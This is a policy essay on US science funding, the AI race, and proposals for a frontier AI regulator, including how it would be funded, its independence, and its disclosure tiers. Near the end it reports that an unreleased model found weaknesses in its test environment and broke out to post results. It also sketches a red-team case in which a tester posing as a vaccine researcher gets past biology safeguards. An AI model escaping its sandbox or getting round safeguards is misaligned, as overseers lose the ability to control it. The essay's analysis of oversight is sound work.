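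They did not expect companies to fill the gap, because companies look for near-term returns. University researchers worked on deep neural networks for decades while many of their colleagues dismissed the idea, and today's AI industry is built on their work. This is a good example, but it is a success chosen in hindsight. It shows that neglected research can be enormously valuable, but not how much of it a government should fund.

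Duffy and Elbaum mistakenly wrote that the science cuts were in the budget bill House Republicans had just passed, a tax and spending package that did not set the foundation's annual budget. The cuts were in President Trump's separate budget request for fiscal year 2026, which proposed reducing the foundation's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress largely refused, and in January 2026 it gave the foundation about $8.75 billion. That total was roughly what Duffy and Elbaum wanted, but the foundation had canceled many existing grants by then.

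They wrote that, for $10 million a year, a national center supported by the National AI Research Resource gives thousands of researchers at 200 universities access to powerful computers, data and software. They compared this with the estimated $170 million that Meta spent to train one model and the $191 million that Google spent on Gemini Ultra.

So one training run cost as much as seventeen to nineteen years of the program. The comparison shows how little public money it takes to let many people do some work with AI. Duffy and Elbaum call the $10 million more efficient, implying that it is better spent. The comparison can't show that, because a training run and a year of access produce different things, and Duffy and Elbaum did not measure the value of either. Even if only two thousand researchers share the money, each gets $5,000 worth of access a year. That might pay for a useful experiment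 in agriculture or materials science, but it isn't enough to train a model like Gemini Ultra.

Segal's spending figures are a better argument for them. The federal government put about $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two totals don't measure quite the same thing, but the private one is more than 30 times larger. A budget that spares AI and cuts other sciences therefore protects the field where private money could most easily replace federal money.

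The White House has since made a different argument about research money. In *Science*, a report to the president, his science adviser Kratsios (2026) says American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend together. He complains that scientific productivity has slowed, that researchers often lose half their time to paperwork, and that review panels discourage unusual ideas. He recommends faster and longer grants and more support for individual scientists.

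Much of this is compatible with "Starving Science." A researcher whose idea is unfashionable, as neural networks once were, might do better under the proposed system than under the current one. Better grantmaking is a reason to change how the foundation spends its money, but it does little to justify cutting its budget by more than half.

### The "AI race" and the values in AI systems

By October 2026 Duffy had come to doubt the idea of an AI race. When students asked CFR about the need to beat China, she answered that nobody agrees on what the race is or where the finish line would be. She said the United States will do better in some areas and China in others, without an uncontested winner. In January she had written that China's state-centered system could prove better suited than Europe's rights-based one to deploying autonomous systems at scale.

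She was more troubled that the United States was "losing to ourselves." She did not say how, but cuts to science and the diplomatic corps would fit.

Several colleagues hold similar views. Jessica Brandt compared the competition to a decathlon because it has many events and no single moment of victory. Sebastian Mallaby said in CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

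Duffy still thinks America must lead. She told the students that developers in authoritarian countries do not generally design technology to reflect due process, accountability and fairness, and that without those values AI will make it easier for governments to control citizens than the reverse. Anthropic makes the related argument that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

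A model's origin affects how it behaves. At its release, DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But open weights allow users to change a model's behavior, and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a version retrained to answer. In a smaller example, DeepSeek's model wrote the closing advice in Froman's article, at his request, on how the United States could spread democratic values and remain "the architect of the AI age."

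Due process is also hard to build into a model. A borrower can appeal a loan refusal because the law requires someone at the bank to hear the appeal, whether the software came from California or Hangzhou. Police can use an American facial recognition system to follow protesters. Duffy told the same students that state and local decisions would determine how police use facial recognition, which implies that the user's choices matter at least as much as the developer's nationality.

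The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 is a harder case. According to Segal, the two disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk even while its Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. The model's American origin did not settle how the American government would use it, but Anthropic could at least object because it still controlled access. If the Pentagon had downloaded an open-weight model instead, its developer could have done little in practice to restrict how it was used, whatever values the developer had tried to build in.

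## What Duffy and her co-authors want from a frontier AI regulator

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that the president had also asked companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for a cybersecurity review up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

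Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the freeze was "a bit of a wake-up call." On July 14 he proposed a permanent body to test such models. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Duffy and two co-authors published a reply the same month.

### How FINRA works and what Hassabis proposed

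Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. It is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US brokers, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business.

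In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a new standards body that would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, and its developer would submit it for review up to thirty days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. Industry would provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and people whom the developers also want to hire.

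Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted something closer to international nuclear governance. In *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, an August podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed why the FINRA model had the best chance. Duffy thought it suited an administration that prefers working with industry to expanding the bureaucracy or relying on international cooperation.

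FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that a former enforcement chief thought FINRA's fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," it labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm counted at least thirteen that seemed to qualify.

### Five questions about the design

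Duffy wrote the July reply, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, with Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, who had advised on AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The three accept that a FINRA-style regulator reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but they think its success depends on the answers to five questions that the proposals leave open.

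| Question | The difficulty | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay the body that judges them. | Separate safety specifications, testing tools and evaluation, and fund them differently. |
| National security | Some findings would be secrets, and spies would target the body. | Agree on how to handle classified findings before the first one. Let a small cleared group advise on threats without writing the tests. |
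| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust a body that reflects only Washington and industry. | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for work on rights such as privacy. |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what evaluators see and employ many of the best testers. | Tie multiyear funding to access, including access to unreleased models. Make evaluation a stable profession. |
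| Measurement | The science is unsettled, and models change after a test. | Certify processes and continuous monitoring, and admit that early results are provisional. |

Measurement may be the regulator's hardest task. Tabassi said on the Lawfare podcast that an AI regulator would have to build the ruler and use it at the same time, whereas drug regulation began when randomized trials were more or less settled. But US officials began reviewing new drugs for safety in 1938, about a decade before the first modern randomized trial, so a regulator can do some good while its methods are still poor.

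Tabassi's other warnings are harder to answer. When a certifier announces that a model has passed, the public takes that to mean it is safe. Once a benchmark decides whether a company can sell its product, the company has a reason to train for the benchmark, and it can test privately and submit the model only when it knows the model will pass. Hassabis would eventually have the body write tests that developers have not seen, which should help keep companies from training for them. But even a secret test covers only what its designers thought of and knew how to measure. Duffy worried that this could turn into "compliance theater."

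### Separating specifications, tools and evaluation

The proposal's main idea is to keep company money out of the most important decisions. Nguyen and colleagues would allow no money from AI companies to influence safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Evaluators could all use the same tools, which would make their results comparable.

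Institutions with a record of public interest work would do the evaluations. Duffy and her co-authors suggest pairing an organization like RAND, which has long experience with classified research, with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

Duffy and her co-authors compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate the mortgage-backed securities they sold before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that expected a low rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a financial reason to be generous. Many securities with the highest rating later lost much of their value.

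A single FINRA-style regulator would reduce that danger because developers would have no other agency to try. Nguyen and colleagues' own plan could bring it back because it involves several evaluators, who may compete to be lenient if developers can choose among them. Someone other than the developers has to assign the work, and Nguyen and colleagues don't explain who would do that or exactly who would pay the evaluators.

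FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public members a majority on its board. Duffy said on the podcast that the margin was about eleven to ten, and that it proves little if public and industry members want the same things. Her example was a governor whose state depends on a particular industry. The example doesn't quite fit, because FINRA's "public governors" are board members without significant ties to the brokerage business and need not hold public office. But her general point still applies, because a professor who hopes to consult for an AI company could count as independent and be just as reluctant to offend it.

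### An illustration: one model and three levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in thirty days. The specification writers have already defined what counts as dangerous help with a biological weapon. The developer connects its model to the shared testing tools. A defense research institution then tests it for biological and cyberattack risks, while a civil liberties group checks whether it reveals personal information.

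The model refuses direct requests about pathogens, but it eventually gives useful advice on one difficult step when a tester pretends to be doing vaccine research. The evaluators report this at the three levels that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

| Level | Who sees it | What it contains in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | The biology safeguards need work, and the rating is provisional. |
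| Lab-confidential finding | The developer | The conversations that got past the safeguards |
| Classified detail | Cleared officials | The pathogen, the step and how much the advice would help an attacker |

The developer repairs the safeguards and the evaluators test them again. Monitoring continues after release because a later update could undo the repair. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model could use the public rating, but would learn only that a problem had existed. Duffy and her co-authors expect officials to classify more and more information unless someone sets limits early, which would leave the hospital knowing even less.

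### Money, access and responsibility

The example assumes that someone neutral paid for the specifications. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source. Philanthropies could pay, but much of their money for technology policy came from technology companies. Schmidt Futures, which helped pay for Duffy's earlier Task Force, drew on the fortune of a former Google chief executive. Brookings, where Tabassi works, lists Google as an unrestricted donor. Congress could appropriate the money, but it could also cut it. Another option is a compulsory fee, like the one listed companies have paid since 2002 to support the body that writes American accounting standards. The money would come from industry, but companies could not withhold it when they disliked a standard. A strict ban on industry funding may therefore exclude one of the better options.

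The example also assumes that the developer cooperates. Putting funding and access in the same agreement would make it harder for a company to withdraw quietly, but would not force the company to sign. FINRA doesn't have this problem because the law requires brokers to join. The SEC's authority over bodies like FINRA concerns the securities business. In a separate Lawfare conversation, the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require testing before release.

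Still, the June freeze suggests that the government can make refusal damaging for companies. Nguyen said on the podcast that many in industry regard the current "voluntary" evaluations as mandatory. A new body might get access the same way, but then it would depend on companies' fear of an arbitrary order, which is a poor basis for an institution also meant to be independent of the government.

Responsibility is the least developed part of the design. If the model in the example passes and later helps someone make a weapon, the evaluators can say they applied the specifications correctly, and the specification writers can say the evaluators missed something. Duffy replied on the podcast that the functions should work together but stay independent, and that evaluators should not set the standard. This is a good answer to the conflict of interest, and separate records might make it easier to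 find out what went wrong. But none of the three functions includes deciding whether the company may release the model, so a developer could apparently ignore a bad rating and release it anyway.

### The case for a statute

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose a clearer chain of authority. A neutral agency such as NIST would set standards, approved independent auditors would apply them, and a government body would license each frontier model. Companies that seriously broke the rules would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would also limit the export-control powers behind the June freeze.

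This keeps much of the separation that Duffy and her co-authors want, adds someone who can refuse, and makes access a legal duty. But a submitted audit would count as approved after a set time, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found a similar problem in OpenAI's June proposal, which would let a company release its model if the government evaluation ran late.

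A statute would not settle the measurement question either. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, in which AI acts harmfully and people cannot supervise or stop it. She warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests exist, there could be a period with no working rules.

Duffy was already describing Congress's inaction in 2024, so she has reason not to wait for it. She said on the podcast that she wanted to improve whatever body the government sets up. But a voluntary body can easily stay voluntary. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told reporters that Hassabis's plan needed a clear and precise roadmap to mandatory rules. The July article needs one too. Its design seems more convincing as a draft for legislation than as a substitute for it.

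### The White House accord

The government has so far chosen a looser approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding." The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists the companies as Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord's safeguards include internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

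Connor Martin, whose CFR article called the pact toothless, used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The pact's signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Martin notes that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise. The pact uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

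Of the five questions, the accord does worst on independence. Companies would choose their own auditors, an arrangement close to the credit-rating one that Nguyen and colleagues warned about. They have also promised to work out standards among themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The accord also does little for measurement, because the companies have not yet set the standards that an auditor would check.

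An auditor can negotiate for whatever access it needs, but a company that finds it too demanding can look for another. Good auditors may also be hard to find. Nguyen complained on the podcast that the labs hire the competent ones and then ask why there are no credible outside auditors. The accord's internal controls are partly meant to stop hackers, which helps national security, but an auditor who discovers a dangerous capability would still need to know which officials to tell and what to keep from the public.

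The agreement does little better on legitimacy. In August, Duffy said that a body designed only by the US government and the frontier companies would lack political legitimacy at home and abroad, and those were the only parties that signed. The administration also had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so the advocacy group ARI and its partners asked for its release in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

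Martin adds that the accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives. A company will move money and computing power from capability to safety only if safety is as profitable, or if failures become expensive enough. An independent evaluator could help by making failures public, but a bad rating might not outweigh the profit from being first. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

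### Which risks Duffy puts first

A regulator with few qualified testers has to decide what to test first. Duffy's October 2026 answers to students on CFR's education site give some idea of her priorities. She said she worries about concentrated power, criminal use, and how hard it has become to separate fact from fiction, but does not fear human extinction from AI. As a parent, she is most concerned that schools are adopting AI after failing to use earlier technology well.

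Many of Duffy's peers share the concern about AI companies' power. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70 percent of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expected frontier AI labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors in 2035. The experts also ranked regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, among their main concerns.

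Lab leaders give more weight to losing control of the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists this risk alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call.

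Their argument applies even without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One was to use GitHub, but the model's test environment had no access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, broke out and posted the results, according to Kahn. If models become much more capable while still treating safeguards as obstacles to finishing a task, people may eventually be unable to stop one in time. Hassabis has a related concern about systems that improve themselves.

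The incident is good evidence that a model can evade a limit without being told to, but weaker evidence that people will lose control altogether, since OpenAI noticed, paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. Amodei's company also sells the technology he warns about, and he acknowledges that critics accuse the company of hype and of seeking rules that favor it.

Duffy was asked only about the end of humanity, so her answer to the students leaves out less extreme losses of control. An AI system that disabled hospitals for a week would be a serious one even if everyone survived. In the July article, she and her co-authors take the danger more seriously than her answer suggests. They want evaluators to see internal models that companies have not deployed, and OpenAI's model was one of those. A review thirty days before release would have come too late to prevent the breakout.

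Martin notes that Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that the labs can cooperate on safety, and Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown among them. Either measure might reduce the danger of losing control of AI, but it would also give a few companies a joint say over how fast the technology develops, the kind of concentrated power Duffy fears. Public interest seats and neutral funding would then be especially valuable, because the companies would have a legitimate reason to act together and outsiders would need a way to tell when they were abusing it.
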